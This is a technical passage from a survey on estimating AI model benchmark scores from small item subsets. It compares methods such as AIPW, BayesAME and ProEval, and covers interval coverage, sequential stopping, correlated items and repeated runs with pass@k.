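None of the older methods consistently beat the plain average. AIPW beat it on 18 of the 19 benchmarks, but only modestly. It lowered the error by an average of 12.6 percent with 50 items, about as much as adding 15 random items would, and by only 2.3 percent with 200.

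The regressions lose accuracy gradually as the new model gets stronger than the reference models. On ImageNet, an image-classification benchmark, Zhang and colleagues used only reference models with less than 80 percent accuracy. Regression beat the plain average for targets similar to those models, but its estimates were much less accurate for targets above 80 percent.

Bowyer and colleagues ran a similar test on seven benchmarks, using 30 reference models and a tenth of the items. The targets were again the top 30 percent of models. The reference models came from either the bottom half, which leaves a gap below the targets, or the bottom 70 percent, which does not. The errors are RMSEs in points.

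| Method | Similar targets | References from bottom 70% | References from bottom 50% | Kendall's τ, bottom 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIPW | 3.02 | 3.52 | 3.57 | 0.77 |
| Random subset, plain average | 3.54 | 3.84 | 3.82 | 0.76 |
| gp-IRT | 2.35 | 4.10 | 4.28 | 0.73 |
| mRMR with kernel ridge regression | 1.93 | 8.58 | 11.36 | 0.51 |
| *Anchor Points* | 4.88 | 10.11 | 11.69 | 0.69 |

AIPW had the lowest error, but its 95 percent confidence interval overlapped with that of the plain average. mRMR with kernel ridge regression was the best method when the target models were similar to the reference models, but its error rose almost sixfold when the reference models came from the bottom half. Its error more than quadrupled even when there was no gap between the reference and target models.

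Most of that error is probably a shift shared by all the targets, since the MAE (10.5 points) was nearly as large as the RMSE. But the share of model pairs in the right order also fell, from 92 to about 76 percent, compared with 88 percent for the plain average, and a uniform shift would not change the ranking. The ranking probably got worse because mRMR picks items of medium difficulty for the reference models. Strong targets pass nearly all of these, so their scores on the subset barely differ.

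### Why BayesAME's results look better

Cordero Encinar and colleagues were more optimistic, concluding that several methods reliably beat the plain average. They used the ten highest-scoring models on each benchmark as targets, removed the next 20 percent to create a gap, and drew half of the remaining models as references. Across all subset sizes, BayesAME's error was 10 to 31 percent lower than the plain average's with pass-fail scores and 29 to 50 percent lower with graded scores.

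Their data support a narrower claim. BayesAME and a Bayesian version of AIPW beat the plain average in all 12 comparisons, six with each kind of score. Regression, item response theory and ProEval did worse than the plain average in all 12. With pass-fail scores on MMLU-Pro, the regression's error was 15 times the plain average's. On four of the six pass-fail benchmarks, BayesAME's buckets were too coarse for it to choose items, so it drew them at random and used the AIPW formula, and its error was within 5 percent of the Bayesian AIPW's. Zhang and colleagues had already recommended AIPW for this situation.

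The main disagreement is over how much AIPW helps. In this study, it cut the error by 6 to 29 percent with pass-fail scores, mostly more than Zhang and colleagues found. Part of the difference may come from the Bayesian version, which sets its own ridge penalty and did at least as well as the original in a direct comparison. The error measure also gives large subsets much more weight than small ones, so these results provide little evidence about a test of 50 items.

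Choosing items still helped with stronger targets, at least where the buckets were fine enough. Compared with using BayesAME on random items, choosing them lowered the error by 5 and 9 percent on two pass-fail benchmarks and by 1 to 27 percent on five with graded scores. BayesAME can do this because all its buckets start with the same variance. If the new model solves some of the hard items in the example, BayesAME raises its predictions for the rest.

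### Choosing the subset but keeping the plain average

BestRand uses reference models only to pick the subset, then reports the target's plain average. In the example, every reference model fails every hard item, so matching their averages leaves the number of hard items in the subset about as random as in an ordinary draw. BestRand therefore loses some of its advantage, but no item gets a coefficient of zero.

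Ling and colleagues tested it with five kinds of difference between reference models and targets. The table gives the MAE in points.

| Reference models → targets | BestRand | Random subset | *ZipBench* | *tinyBenchmarks* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle scores → high and low scores | 1.60 | 1.81 | 2.03 | 2.34 |
| Low scores → high scores | 1.74 | 2.02 | 2.43 | 2.46 |
| High scores → low scores | 1.61 | 1.78 | 2.30 | 3.03 |
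| Some model families → others | 1.70 | 1.97 | 2.16 | 2.20 |
| Older models → newer models | 1.73 | 2.01 | 2.15 | 2.27 |

BestRand's error was 10 to 14 percent lower than a random subset's in every row, nearly the same gain as with similar targets. *ZipBench* did better than random subsets when the targets were similar, but worse in all five of these tests. The comparison did not include AIPW.

### How closely these tests resemble a new release

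Zhang and colleagues' split is in one way harsher than most releases, because an evaluator normally has results for the best current models, not just the bottom half. Bowyer and colleagues' split, which uses the bottom 70 percent, is closer to a routine release. Cordero Encinar and colleagues removed the models just below the targets, which is more like a sudden jump in ability. All three studies ranked models by their scores on the benchmark itself, so every target was guaranteed to be stronger on it, whereas a real release may be stronger on one benchmark and no better on another. Only Ling and colleagues split older models from newer ones, but a newer model isn't always stronger.

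In other ways the tests are probably too easy. Zhang et al., Bowyer et al. and Cordero Encinar et al. all took much of their data from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which gives weak and strong models the same questions in the same format. A frontier release may reason for longer or use tools that earlier models didn't have. It could then succeed on a different mix of items, and splitting a list of older models can't reproduce that change.

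### Similarity to the reference models

Two models with the same score can still pass different items. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured how similar each target was to the reference models:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Agreement is the share of items that both models pass or both fail, and expected agreement is the share that two unrelated models with the same scores would reach. Two models that each score 80 percent would agree on 68 percent of items by chance. If they agree on 84 percent, their similarity is 0.5. The target's overall similarity is its average similarity to all the reference models.

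They compared this similarity with each target's error, divided by √(p(1 − p)), where p is the target's score, because very high and very low scores are easier to estimate. For ridge regression on a random subset, the correlation between similarity and error was below −0.2 on 13 of the 19 benchmarks, so less similar targets tended to have larger errors. AIPW showed the same pattern because its predictions are less accurate for unusual models and so remove less of the variance. The plain average did not show this pattern. On ImageNet, AIPW with 50 items had a lower error overall than the plain average with 100 items, but a higher error for the least similar targets.

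Similarity is of limited use as a warning sign for a single model. A correlation of −0.2 explains only 4 percent of the variation in errors. The evaluator also has to estimate similarity from the subset. With 50 items, the 84 percent agreement in the example has a standard error of about 5 points, which makes the similarity uncertain by about 0.16.

A model from an unfamiliar developer seems to be less of a problem than a stronger one. Bowyer and colleagues left out each of five model families in turn, including Qwen and Llama, and used it as the target. The RMSE of mRMR with kernel ridge regression rose only from 1.90 to 1.92 points and was still the lowest, while gp-IRT's RMSE rose from 2.33 to 2.61. Leaving out the Mixtral models had a larger effect on the adaptive test ATLAS, so the result may not hold for every family or method.

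### Negative transfer and when to abstain

*Negative transfer* occurs when data from badly matched reference models make an estimate worse. Huang and colleagues tested this for ProEval on GSM8K by building the prior from one pair of reference models at a time. The worst pairs gave errors up to 100 times as large as those from the best pairs. This ratio doesn't show whether the worst pairs did worse than random sampling. It is also so large partly because the best of around a hundred pairs will land very close to the true score by luck.

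Predictions from a single reference model were off by more than 10 points when that model was Gemma 3 12B and by more than 7 points when it was Gemini 3 Pro, so a reference model can be too weak or too strong. Predictions between Gemma 3 27B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in either direction, were accurate to within one point.

ProEval tries to prevent negative transfer by filtering the reference models:

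1. Collect every model's item scores on other benchmarks, and compress them to a few coordinates.
2. Fit a set of bell-shaped clusters to the models' positions.
3. Build the prior only from reference models in the target's cluster.
4. Give no estimate if the cluster has fewer than three models.

Refusing to give an estimate, or *abstaining*, is sensible, but the filter requires the target's results on other benchmarks. If a model has no earlier results, ProEval uses all the reference models unfiltered, so a completely new model doesn't get this protection. A prior based on only three models can also easily miss how the target differs from them.

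ProEval can do worse than random sampling when the new model is an outlier. Clustering on the SVAMP benchmark would place GPT-3.5 Turbo outside the main group of models. ProEval's error for this model was larger than random sampling's on four of seven benchmarks, and ProEval gave no improvement on average.

The evaluator should apply the filter before choosing items, while a random sample is still possible.

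Evaluating several new models jointly can also cause negative transfer. Cordero Encinar and colleagues extended BayesAME to evaluate ten targets together, using each target's results to inform the predictions for the others. The joint version needed fewer items when the targets behaved alike. When they didn't, it was slightly less accurate than evaluating each target separately, and about as accurate as AIPW.

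### Saturated benchmarks

Structured methods can also fail when the new model is no stronger than expected. One cause is *saturation*, when models solve nearly every item in a pool. The mean of a random sample then has a smaller standard error. With 100 items drawn at random from 1,000, the standard error is 1.6 points for a model that solves 97 percent of the pool, compared with 4.35 points for one that solves 70 percent. But the differences between models shrink too, so a sample of this size can't reliably distinguish a 96 percent model from a 98 percent one.

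Saturation also increases the number of items that every reference model solves, and a regression ignores these items. Suppose there are 900 of them, and the 97 percent model fails 20, perhaps because it refuses some harmless questions that earlier models answered. A regression that predicts the other 100 items perfectly still estimates the score at 99 percent. This two-point bias is larger than the random sample's standard error, and running more items doesn't remove it.

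### Leaked subsets and training against a short test

A fixed subset is convenient to publish, but its questions and answers can then end up in training data. Suppose a model would normally solve 70 percent of a pool of 1,000 items, but has memorised the answers to a published subset of 100. It scores 100 percent on that subset, although its average over all 1,000 items is 73 percent. A new random sample from the pool gives an unbiased estimate of the 73 percent, but that figure still includes three points that come from memorisation. If the whole pool has leaked, even an accurate estimate of the model's average score no longer measures its ability.

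The protection comes from drawing the sample after training. A random subset that everyone reuses can leak like any other, and so can BestRand's subset. Keeping the subset secret may not be enough either. Bowyer and colleagues see mRMR's tendency to select the same questions from different sets of reference models as an advantage, but it also means that anyone with a public score matrix could work out many of the questions.

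Developers can overfit to a short test without seeing the answers, by using it to choose between versions of a model. Suppose a team compares 20 equally good versions on the same 100 of 1,000 items, and the results of any two versions differ on a fifth of the items. The highest-scoring version will, on average, score 5.6 points above its average on all 1,000 items. This bias affects random subsets as much as carefully chosen ones. Testing that version on a new random sample gives an unbiased estimate.

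Unequal weights can make the problem worse. Each item is worth one point in a plain average of 100 items, but in a clustered subset, an item that represents 50 of the 1,000 original items is worth five. A developer who fixes the model's failure on that item gains five points, even if the model does no better on the other 49 items in the cluster.

### New prompts and tools

Changing the prompt format, time limit or available tools can make some items easier and leave others unchanged. A random sample of items still gives an unbiased estimate of the score under the new conditions, but the evaluator can't compare that score directly with older ones. The same would be true after running the full benchmark.

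For structured methods, the score matrix goes out of date. Suppose 400 of 1,000 items need calculation and 600 need only careful reading. Every reference model's success rate is 10 points higher on the reading items than on the calculation items. A regression could then ignore the reading items and estimate the full score as the calculation score plus six points. If a new model has a code interpreter, it might solve 90 percent of the calculation items but only 60 percent of the reading items. Its true score would be 72 percent, but the regression would estimate 96 percent.

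AIPW would stay close to 72 percent on average, but it would lose much of its advantage in precision. An evaluator can check for this kind of change by running an old reference model on the subset under the new conditions. If the model's results improve on some kinds of items but not others, the old score matrix is no longer a safe basis for predictions.

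## How can an evaluator know how wrong a small-sample estimate may be?

An evaluator can express the uncertainty in an estimate as a confidence interval or a credible interval. A 95 percent *confidence interval* comes from a procedure whose intervals contain the true score in 95 percent of repeated random draws of test items, so it relies on how the evaluator drew the items. A 95 percent *credible interval* contains the true score with 95 percent probability, given the observed scores and a statistical model of how scores behave, so it relies on that model being right. Xiao and colleagues gave a new AI model's position in a ranking a probability of 65 percent or more. Like a credible interval, that probability relied on a statistical model, which assumed that answers to different questions were independent.

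The usual test for either kind is *coverage*, the share of intervals that contain the true score over many repeated evaluations.

### Small samples and success rates near 0 or 100 percent

The ordinary confidence interval extends 1.96 estimated standard errors on either side of the observed success rate. If a model passes 20 of 20 items, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval has zero width. If it passes 19, the interval's upper limit is 104.6 percent. Even with 100 items, the upper limit exceeds 100 percent when the model fails one, two or three of them.

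Edwin Wilson published a better interval in 1927. It includes every success rate p that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, but calculates the standard error from p itself. With z = 1.96 and an observed rate of p̂, its end points are

( p̂ + z²/2n ± z√( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / (1 + z²/n)

To compute a simple credible interval, an evaluator first assumes that all success rates are equally likely. After S successes and F failures, the updated beliefs follow a Beta(1 + S, 1 + F) distribution, and the interval runs from its 2.5th to its 97.5th percentile. The table compares the three intervals for items drawn from a very large pool.

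| Result | Normal approximation | Wilson | Beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 of 100 | 61.0–79.0% | 60.4–78.1% | 60.4–78.1% |
| 19 of 20 | 85.4–104.6% | 76.4–99.1% | 76.2–98.8% |
| 20 of 20 | 100–100% | 83.9–100% | 83.9–99.9% |

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) used simulated tests to measure how often such intervals contain the true rate. The CLT, or central limit theorem, is the basis of the normal approximation. With 100 items, normal intervals labelled 95 percent contained the true rate only 92.5 percent of the time. Intervals from the *bootstrap*, which repeatedly resamples the observed scores, were also too narrow. Wilson and Beta intervals contained the true rate about as often as their labels stated, even in very small samples.

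The Beta interval had an advantage in that test because the simulation drew the true success rates from the same uniform distribution that the interval assumes. When the researchers drew the rates from other distributions, the Beta interval's coverage was still generally as good as or better than the normal interval's. Either alternative takes one line of code, so there is little reason to use the normal approximation for a small sample.

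### When the model behind an interval is wrong

Wilson's formula applies only to a plain average of randomly drawn items. Structured estimators need their own intervals, and these can be far too narrow if the estimate is biased. Suppose a method has a standard error of 2 points but its estimates for the target average 3 points too low. Its 95 percent intervals then contain the true score only 68 percent of the time. If more items reduce the standard error to 1 point and leave the bias unchanged, coverage falls to 15 percent because the intervals narrow around the wrong value.

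ProEval is especially vulnerable to this because its calculated variance can fall almost to zero after 14 items. In item response theory, the standard error in the earlier example of correlated items should be 24 percent larger. Using the uncorrected standard error lowers coverage from 95 to about 89 percent, and errors in the item curves lower it further. Cordero Encinar and colleagues write that the intervals of existing methods often fail to reflect the remaining uncertainty.

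*Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) adds credible intervals to a neural version of item response theory and checks their calibration on answers left out of the fitting. This check is useful, but good predictions of single answers do not guarantee a good interval for a model's average score. If the predictions are two points too high for one model and two points too low for another, they can look well calibrated overall even though both models' averages are wrong.

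Wu and colleagues select items at random and calculate the interval from how much that selection makes the corrected estimates vary, rather than from their model of abilities. A poor model makes the interval wider, but the interval remains approximately valid in large samples.

### Checking coverage on held-out models

An evaluator with a score matrix can measure coverage directly:

1. Set aside some models with known full-pool scores, preferably the newest or strongest, and build the method without them.
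2. Treat one of these models as the target, draw a subset, and calculate the interval from those scores alone.
3. Repeat with many subsets and many held-out models, and count how often the interval contains the known score.
4. Compare coverage between weak and strong models, and between old and new ones.

The last step is necessary because 95 percent coverage overall could mean 99 percent coverage for nine tenths of the models and 59 percent for the strongest tenth.

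Wu and colleagues sorted about 4,400 models by release date, built their method on the older half and tested it on the newer half, with 100 random runs per model. Coverage was close to 95 percent, falling less than one percentage point short at the smallest budgets, and did not vary systematically with release date or accuracy. This test provides much stronger evidence than a check on models similar to the reference models, but with 100 runs per model, the coverage for any single model is still uncertain by about two points.

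The smallest budgets in that test were 2.5 percent of each pool, or about 240 and 300 questions, so the result provides little evidence about a test of 50 items. A guarantee for any sample size exists, but its simplest version is useless here. Wu and colleagues calculate that with 1,200 answers it would give an interval of ±157 points, mainly because it has to allow for very large importance weights.

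A method that always picks the same subset has no random draws to repeat, so each held-out model shows only once whether the interval contains its true score. Twenty models are far too few to tell 95 percent coverage from 85 percent.

### Stopping when the estimate looks settled

All these intervals assume that the evaluator fixed the number of items in advance. Evaluators may be tempted to watch the results come in and stop once they look clear, but Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) warn in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* that such "peeking" invalidates ordinary intervals.

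Suppose a model's true success rate is 95 percent, and the evaluator plans to stop as soon as the normal-approximation confidence interval is narrow enough. The model has a 36 percent chance of passing all of the first 20 items. If it does, the interval has no width, so the evaluator stops and reports 100 percent. An early failure would have led to more testing and a better estimate, so under this rule testing tends to stop when the estimate is too high.

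Stopping when a result becomes significant has a similar effect. Suppose a model must succeed on more than 70 percent of tasks, and its true rate is exactly 70 percent. If the evaluator checks the results once, the 95 percent interval has about a 5 percent chance of wrongly excluding 70 percent. With five equally spaced checks, the chance that at least one interval wrongly excludes it rises to about 14 percent.

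An estimate can also look stable simply because each new item has little effect on the average. For a model that succeeds on 70 percent of a large pool of items, adding ten items to a sample of 400 typically changes the average by less than 0.4 percentage points, but the standard error is still 2.3 points.

BayesAME stops when the estimate has stayed within a narrow range over a window of recent items and the 95 percent credible interval for the pool average is narrower than a chosen limit. Cordero Encinar and colleagues set the threshold for the range at 0.5 points in their experiments and varied the threshold for the interval from 0.5 to 3 points. The interval threshold mostly determined when the method stopped.

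If BayesAME's statistical model is correct, stopping early does not invalidate its credible interval, because the interval's probability depends only on the scores observed. A wrong model, however, can both make the interval too narrow and end the test too soon. The main experiments compare the error at the stopping point with the number of items run. This comparison helps in choosing a method but does not measure how often the interval contains the true score.

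### Intervals that allow for repeated looks

One remedy is to decide in advance how often to look and widen every interval accordingly. Arviv and colleagues use a method from the statistician Stuart Pocock, which for five looks replaces 1.96 standard errors with about 2.41. This makes all five intervals 23 percent wider but brings the chance that any of them misses the true score back to 5 percent.

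Arviv and colleagues applied sequential testing to 206 models on a set of image-and-text benchmarks. Stopping at a margin of error of ±2.5 points reduced the number of items by 80 percent. Most of that reduction came from accepting ±2.5 points instead of the roughly ±1.4 that the full 14,400 items give, and a fixed sample of the right size would reduce the number of items by much the same amount. Sequential testing is more useful when the right sample size depends on something unknown, such as the gap between two models. Pairs more than 2 points apart usually needed at most 40 percent of the items, while pairs less than 1.2 points apart typically needed them all.

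Other methods let the evaluator check the estimate after every item. *Cer-Eval* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) groups questions by text similarity and the target's scores so far. The algorithm runs the next question from whichever group would reduce the total uncertainty most, and stops when the guaranteed error is small enough. Its error formula includes an allowance for continuous checking, and this allowance grows very slowly with the number of items.

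On MMLU, the algorithm saved 30 to 40 percent of the 14,042 questions for a target error of about ±1.5 points. It still needed at least 8,400, whereas a random sample of about 4,000, fixed in advance, would give a normal-approximation interval of that width. The algorithm's intervals always contained the true value in the reported tests, another sign that they are conservative. The formal guarantee for the grouped version requires groups with particular properties, and the algorithm has to learn its groups from the data.

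A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals, one after each item, with at least a 95 percent chance that all of them contain the true score. An evaluator can therefore stop at any time, for any reason. One way to build it is by imaginary betting. For each possible success rate m, the evaluator starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it after every randomly drawn item by

1 + λ(s − m)

where s is the score and λ is the size of the bet, chosen before seeing the score. If m is the true rate, the stake does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. The interval after each item consists of all the values of m whose stakes have never reached 20. For m = 50 percent and λ = 1, a pass multiplies the stake by 1.5 and a failure halves it. Eight passes in a row raise the stake to 25.6, which rules out 50 percent.

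*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) combines such bets with predictions from earlier models' results. Bad predictions make the intervals wider but not invalid. Very unequal selection probabilities also widen the intervals, because large importance weights force the bets to be small. In simulations with 500 questions, no selection rule was always best, and equal-chance sampling was competitive for every type of target. A simple random sample may therefore be a good choice for an evaluator who wants to be able to stop at any time.

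Evaluators can save more testing when the goal is to rank models. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) stops testing each model once it is clearly inside or outside the top three. For 395 models on MMLU, this took 6.2 percent of the full evaluation because most models ranked far below the top. Ordering similar models is much harder. Among the twenty highest-scoring models, running half of the benchmark established only half of the true pairwise orderings.

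### Errors that all models share

A separate interval for each model does not show how much error the models have in common when they all run on the same random subset. Ling and colleagues derive the size of this shared error. They assume that each model's item scores have variance σ² and that any two models' item scores have correlation ρ. With k items from a pool of N, the usual standard error for one model can be written as c(k)·σ, where

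c(k) = √( (N − k) / (k(N − 1)) )

The average error over M models has the standard deviation

s = c(k)·σ·√( ρ + (1 − ρ)/M )

If each model's error has variance v and each pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance of the sum of M errors is the total of M variances of v and M(M − 1) covariances of ρv. Dividing by M² gives the variance of the mean error, v(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M). Only the second term in the parentheses shrinks as M grows.

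For N = 1,000, k = 100, σ² = 0.21 and ρ = 0.4, one model's estimated score has a standard error of 4.35 points. If 20 models are tested on the same random subset, the standard error of their average score is 2.9 points, and it would still be 2.75 points with infinitely many models. If each of the 20 models had its own random subset, their errors would largely cancel, and the standard error of the average would be about 1 point.

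The MAE over the models is always at least as large as the shared error. Ling and colleagues use this to show that the chance of an MAE above t is at least about 2Φ(−t/s), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. In the example, at least 8 percent of subsets have an MAE above 5 points. Because the models share this error, a bad draw makes many of the 20 intervals miss at once, so checking coverage on 20 models with one subset is not equivalent to 20 independent checks.

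### Why differences can be more accurate than levels

The shared error cancels when we subtract one model's score from another's. In the example, a model's lead over the average of all 20 has a standard error of 3.3 points, compared with 4.35 for its own score. For two individual models, the standard error of the difference is

c(k)·σ·√( 2(1 − ρ) )

which is 4.8 points. With separate subsets it would be 6.2. Even with a shared subset, the difference between two models is more accurate than either model's own score only when ρ is above 0.5. At ρ = 0.8, for example, the standard error of the difference falls to 2.75 points.

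Checking whether two models' separate intervals overlap is therefore a poor way to tell which model is better. The evaluator should subtract one model's score from the other's on each item and calculate an interval for the average difference. With few items, the normal approximation fails here too, and Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova recommend a Bayesian interval that allows for the correlation between the models.

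### How correlated items reduce information

If an evaluator draws items individually at random from a fixed pool, correlation between the items does not invalidate an interval for the pool's average. Correlation matters when the evaluator draws items in groups, or wants to estimate an ability or a success rate beyond the pool.

Reading tests often have several questions about each passage. Suppose a test has ten passages with ten questions each, and scores on questions about the same passage have a correlation of 0.3. The variance of the average score is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times what it would be if the questions were independent, so the 100 questions are only as informative as 27 independent ones. A 95 percent interval that ignores the grouping would contain the true average only about 69 percent of the time. *Clustered standard errors* account for the correlations within each passage, but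 they are unreliable when there are few passages. In simulations by Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, only a Bayesian model that included the groups produced intervals that contained the true value as often as they should at every sample size.

Weaker correlations can matter in a large test. If n equally informative items have an average correlation of r after accounting for ability, they provide as much information about ability as

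n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent items. This number can never exceed 1/r, however many items the evaluator adds. Li and colleagues measured average correlations of 0.002 on GSM8K and 0.004 on HellaSwag. A rough 2026 estimate for the mathematics benchmark Omni-MATH is 0.0008. The table gives the equivalent number of independent items if these values are right.

| Average correlation | 100 items | 500 items | 1,000 items | Maximum |
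|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0008 (Omni-MATH) | 93 | 357 | 556 | 1,250 |
| 0.002 (GSM8K) | 83 | 250 | 334 | 500 |
| 0.004 (HellaSwag) | 72 | 167 | 200 | 250 |

At a correlation of 0.004 between items, the 501st item adds about 11 percent as much information as the first. Treating such items as independent is reasonable for a test of 40 items but not for one of 1,000.

Such small correlations are hard to measure. The estimate from 200 Omni-MATH problems was 0.0015 with an uncertainty of 0.0010, so the maximum could be from 400 to 2,000 items. The formula also assumes that new items are as correlated with the old items as the old items are with each other. Items on new topics can lower the average correlation and raise the maximum.

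## How should a budget be divided between tasks and repeated runs?

The formulas so far have mostly treated a model's score on each item as fixed, so running an item twice would add no information. In practice, an agent may fix a bug on one attempt and fail on the next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran twelve agent configurations ten times each on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Each configuration's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory removes the randomness from a model's output, did not make the scores repeatable.

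### Between-task and within-task variance

Let p_i be the chance that the target passes task i on a single run. The *between-task variance*, V_between, is the variance of p_i across the pool. The *within-task variance*, V_within, is the average of p_i(1 − p_i), which is the variance of a single run on a given task. If the evaluator draws n tasks from a large pool and runs each one r times, the variance of the average score is

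V_between/n + V_within/(n·r)

More tasks reduce both terms, but more runs per task reduce only the second. With one run per task, the two parts add up to the familiar p(1 − p). For a model that succeeds 70 percent of the time, the total is 0.21, which might consist of 0.15 between tasks and 0.06 within them. A budget of 200 runs then gives:

| Tasks | Runs per task | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
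| 200 | 1 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 2 | 4.2 |
| 50 | 4 | 5.7 |
| 20 | 10 | 8.8 |

Every row has the same total number of runs, so the second term stays constant while the first grows as the number of tasks falls. If there are enough tasks and each run costs the same, one run per task gives the most precise average.

The example is close to real measurements. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 69 percent, with a variance of 0.151 between tasks and 0.065 within tasks. On average, a model got the same result in all five runs on four fifths of the problems. Even unlimited repeats would have narrowed the median model's confidence interval by only 14 percent.

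These models ran at a low temperature, and agents can be less consistent. DeepSWE-preview, one of Bjarnason and colleagues' agents, averaged 34.4 percent with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points between runs. Over 500 tasks, that implies a within-task variance of about 0.11, roughly half of the total variance.

Repeated runs are also easy to mistake for independent results. Treating 50 tasks with four runs each as 200 independent results gives a standard error of 3.2 points. That is too small for the average over the whole task pool, where the standard error is 5.7, and too large for the average on those 50 tasks alone, where it is 1.7. Zhou and colleagues found that intervals calculated this way were typically too narrow or too wide by a factor of about two.

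### When repeats are worth their cost

Once the evaluator has run every task in the pool, only repeated runs can add precision. The finite-pool correction then removes the between-task term. On a fixed pool of 50 tasks, one run each gives a standard error of 3.5 points, and four runs each give 1.7. These standard errors don't apply to similar tasks outside the pool.

Creating more tasks may be possible but expensive. If preparing a task costs c_task and running it once costs c_run, the best number of runs per task is

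√( V_within × c_task / (V_between × c_run) )

In the example, a task that costs as much to prepare as ten runs justifies two runs.

Repeats help more when two models are compared on the same tasks, because much of the between-task variance cancels. Suppose both models have the variances in the example and their pass probabilities have a correlation of 0.9 across tasks. On 50 tasks, the standard error of the difference is 5.5 points with one run per task and 3.5 with four. Running 200 tasks once each would lower it further, to 2.7 points. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that randomness between runs usually added more noise to such comparisons than the choice of questions did. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest significant difference was 11 points when the models were treated as if they had answered different questions. Comparing them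 question by question lowered it to 8 points, and also averaging over many runs lowered it to between 2 and 4.

A developer who wants to know whether an agent can handle one particular task also needs repeated runs. An agent with a 60 percent chance of success and one with a 99 percent chance will both usually pass a single run. But the first will pass ten out of ten runs only 0.6 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for the second.

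### Giving uncertain tasks more runs

For a fixed pool of tasks, the number of runs for each task should, under Neyman's rule, be proportional to the spread of its results, √(p_i(1 − p_i)), where p_i is its pass rate. A task with a 50 percent pass rate should get 2.3 times as many runs as one with a 95 percent pass rate. Jo and Wilson suggest estimating these spreads from a short first round. But if that round has four runs per task, a task with an 80 percent pass rate has a 41 percent chance of being passed every time, which makes its spread look like zero.

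Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs*, handle this with a Bayesian model that estimates each task's spread from the first-round results of all tasks and never gives an estimate of exactly zero. They also fix the first round's weight in the final score in advance, which keeps the score unbiased even though the first round determines the second.

Across 107 combinations of model and benchmark, this method lowered the variance by an average of 13 percent with 8 runs per task and 34 percent with 64, which reduced the standard error by about 7 and 19 percent. Knowing the true pass rates would have cut the variance by about 60 percent. With 8 runs per task, the method saved no time, because running every task slightly more often reached about the same precision sooner.

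Repeats also provide evidence of how precise a score is. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, consider a plan of five runs on each of 880 programming tasks. If all five runs on each task would agree, one run per task gives the same score as the full plan, but an evaluator who runs each task only once can't tell whether they would. They therefore run every task once and a random quarter twice, and use the number of disagreements to calculate an uncertainty interval for the score. With the same 1,100 runs, these intervals were narrower than those from uniform random sampling for 15 of 16 model configurations, by a median of 31 percent.

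### Estimating pass@k

Estimating some measures requires more than one run per task. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which suits a user who can check several answers and keep the best. *Pass^k* is the chance that all k succeed, which matters to someone who needs the same task to work every time.

The average score does not determine either measure. A model that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest has an average score and a pass@5 of 50 percent. A model with a 50 percent chance of solving each task on every run has the same average but a pass@5 of 97 percent.

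Suppose a model passes c of m runs on a task. The standard unbiased estimates count the possible sets of k runs:

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k)/C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k)/C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b runs from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. With three passes in ten runs, pass@5 is 1 − 21/252 = 92 percent. Putting the observed 30 percent into 1 − (1 − p)⁵ gives only 83 percent, and this shortcut is too low on average. The unbiased estimates need at least k runs per task.

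DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4 percent of tasks in an average run. It solved 52.9 percent at least once in five runs (pass@5) and 15.5 percent in all five (pass^5). Tasks that it solved every time therefore account for less than half of its single-run score.

Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Don't Pass@k* for replacing pass@k with a Bayesian estimate of the average pass rate. With pass-fail scores and no earlier evidence, a question passed in c of m runs gets an estimated pass rate of (c + 1)/(m + 2), and the overall score is the average of these estimates. The method also has an exact formula for the uncertainty and extends to graded answers.

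One study ran 11 models 80 times on four mathematics competitions and measured how many runs it took for the models' ranking to settle. On two of the competitions, the ranking by Bayesian score settled after an average of about 44 and 27 runs per question, compared with about 70 and 49 for pass@k. On the other two, the pass@k ranking often did not settle at all.

The Bayesian score always ranks models in the same order as their plain averages, so the improvement in ranking does not come from the Bayesian calculation. The test also favours averages, since it defined the correct ranking as the ranking by average after 80 runs. A user who cares about the best of several attempts still needs pass@k. With few runs, the Bayesian score is also a poor estimate of a model's success rate. With four runs per question, a model that succeeds 90 percent of the time scores 77 percent on average.

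### Choosing the next prompt to run

*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many prompts have a pass rate above a threshold, such as 90 percent. The method keeps a Beta distribution for each prompt's pass rate. Before each run, it picks the prompt for which one more result is expected to reduce the variance of this count the most.

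This can favour different prompts from those favoured by Neyman's rule. Starting from a uniform prior, a prompt that has passed ten out of ten runs has a 69 percent chance of being above the 90 percent threshold, so it is still unclear which side it falls on. A prompt that has passed five out of ten has almost no chance of being above it. The next run should therefore go to the first prompt, although the second has more variable results.

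The agent tests used 15 household tasks in a text-based simulator and 27 web-search questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. On these tasks, the method needed 43 to 44 percent fewer runs than cycling through all the prompts. The agent passed 17 of the 27 GAIA questions in a single run, but the most likely number of questions with a pass rate above 90 percent was six.

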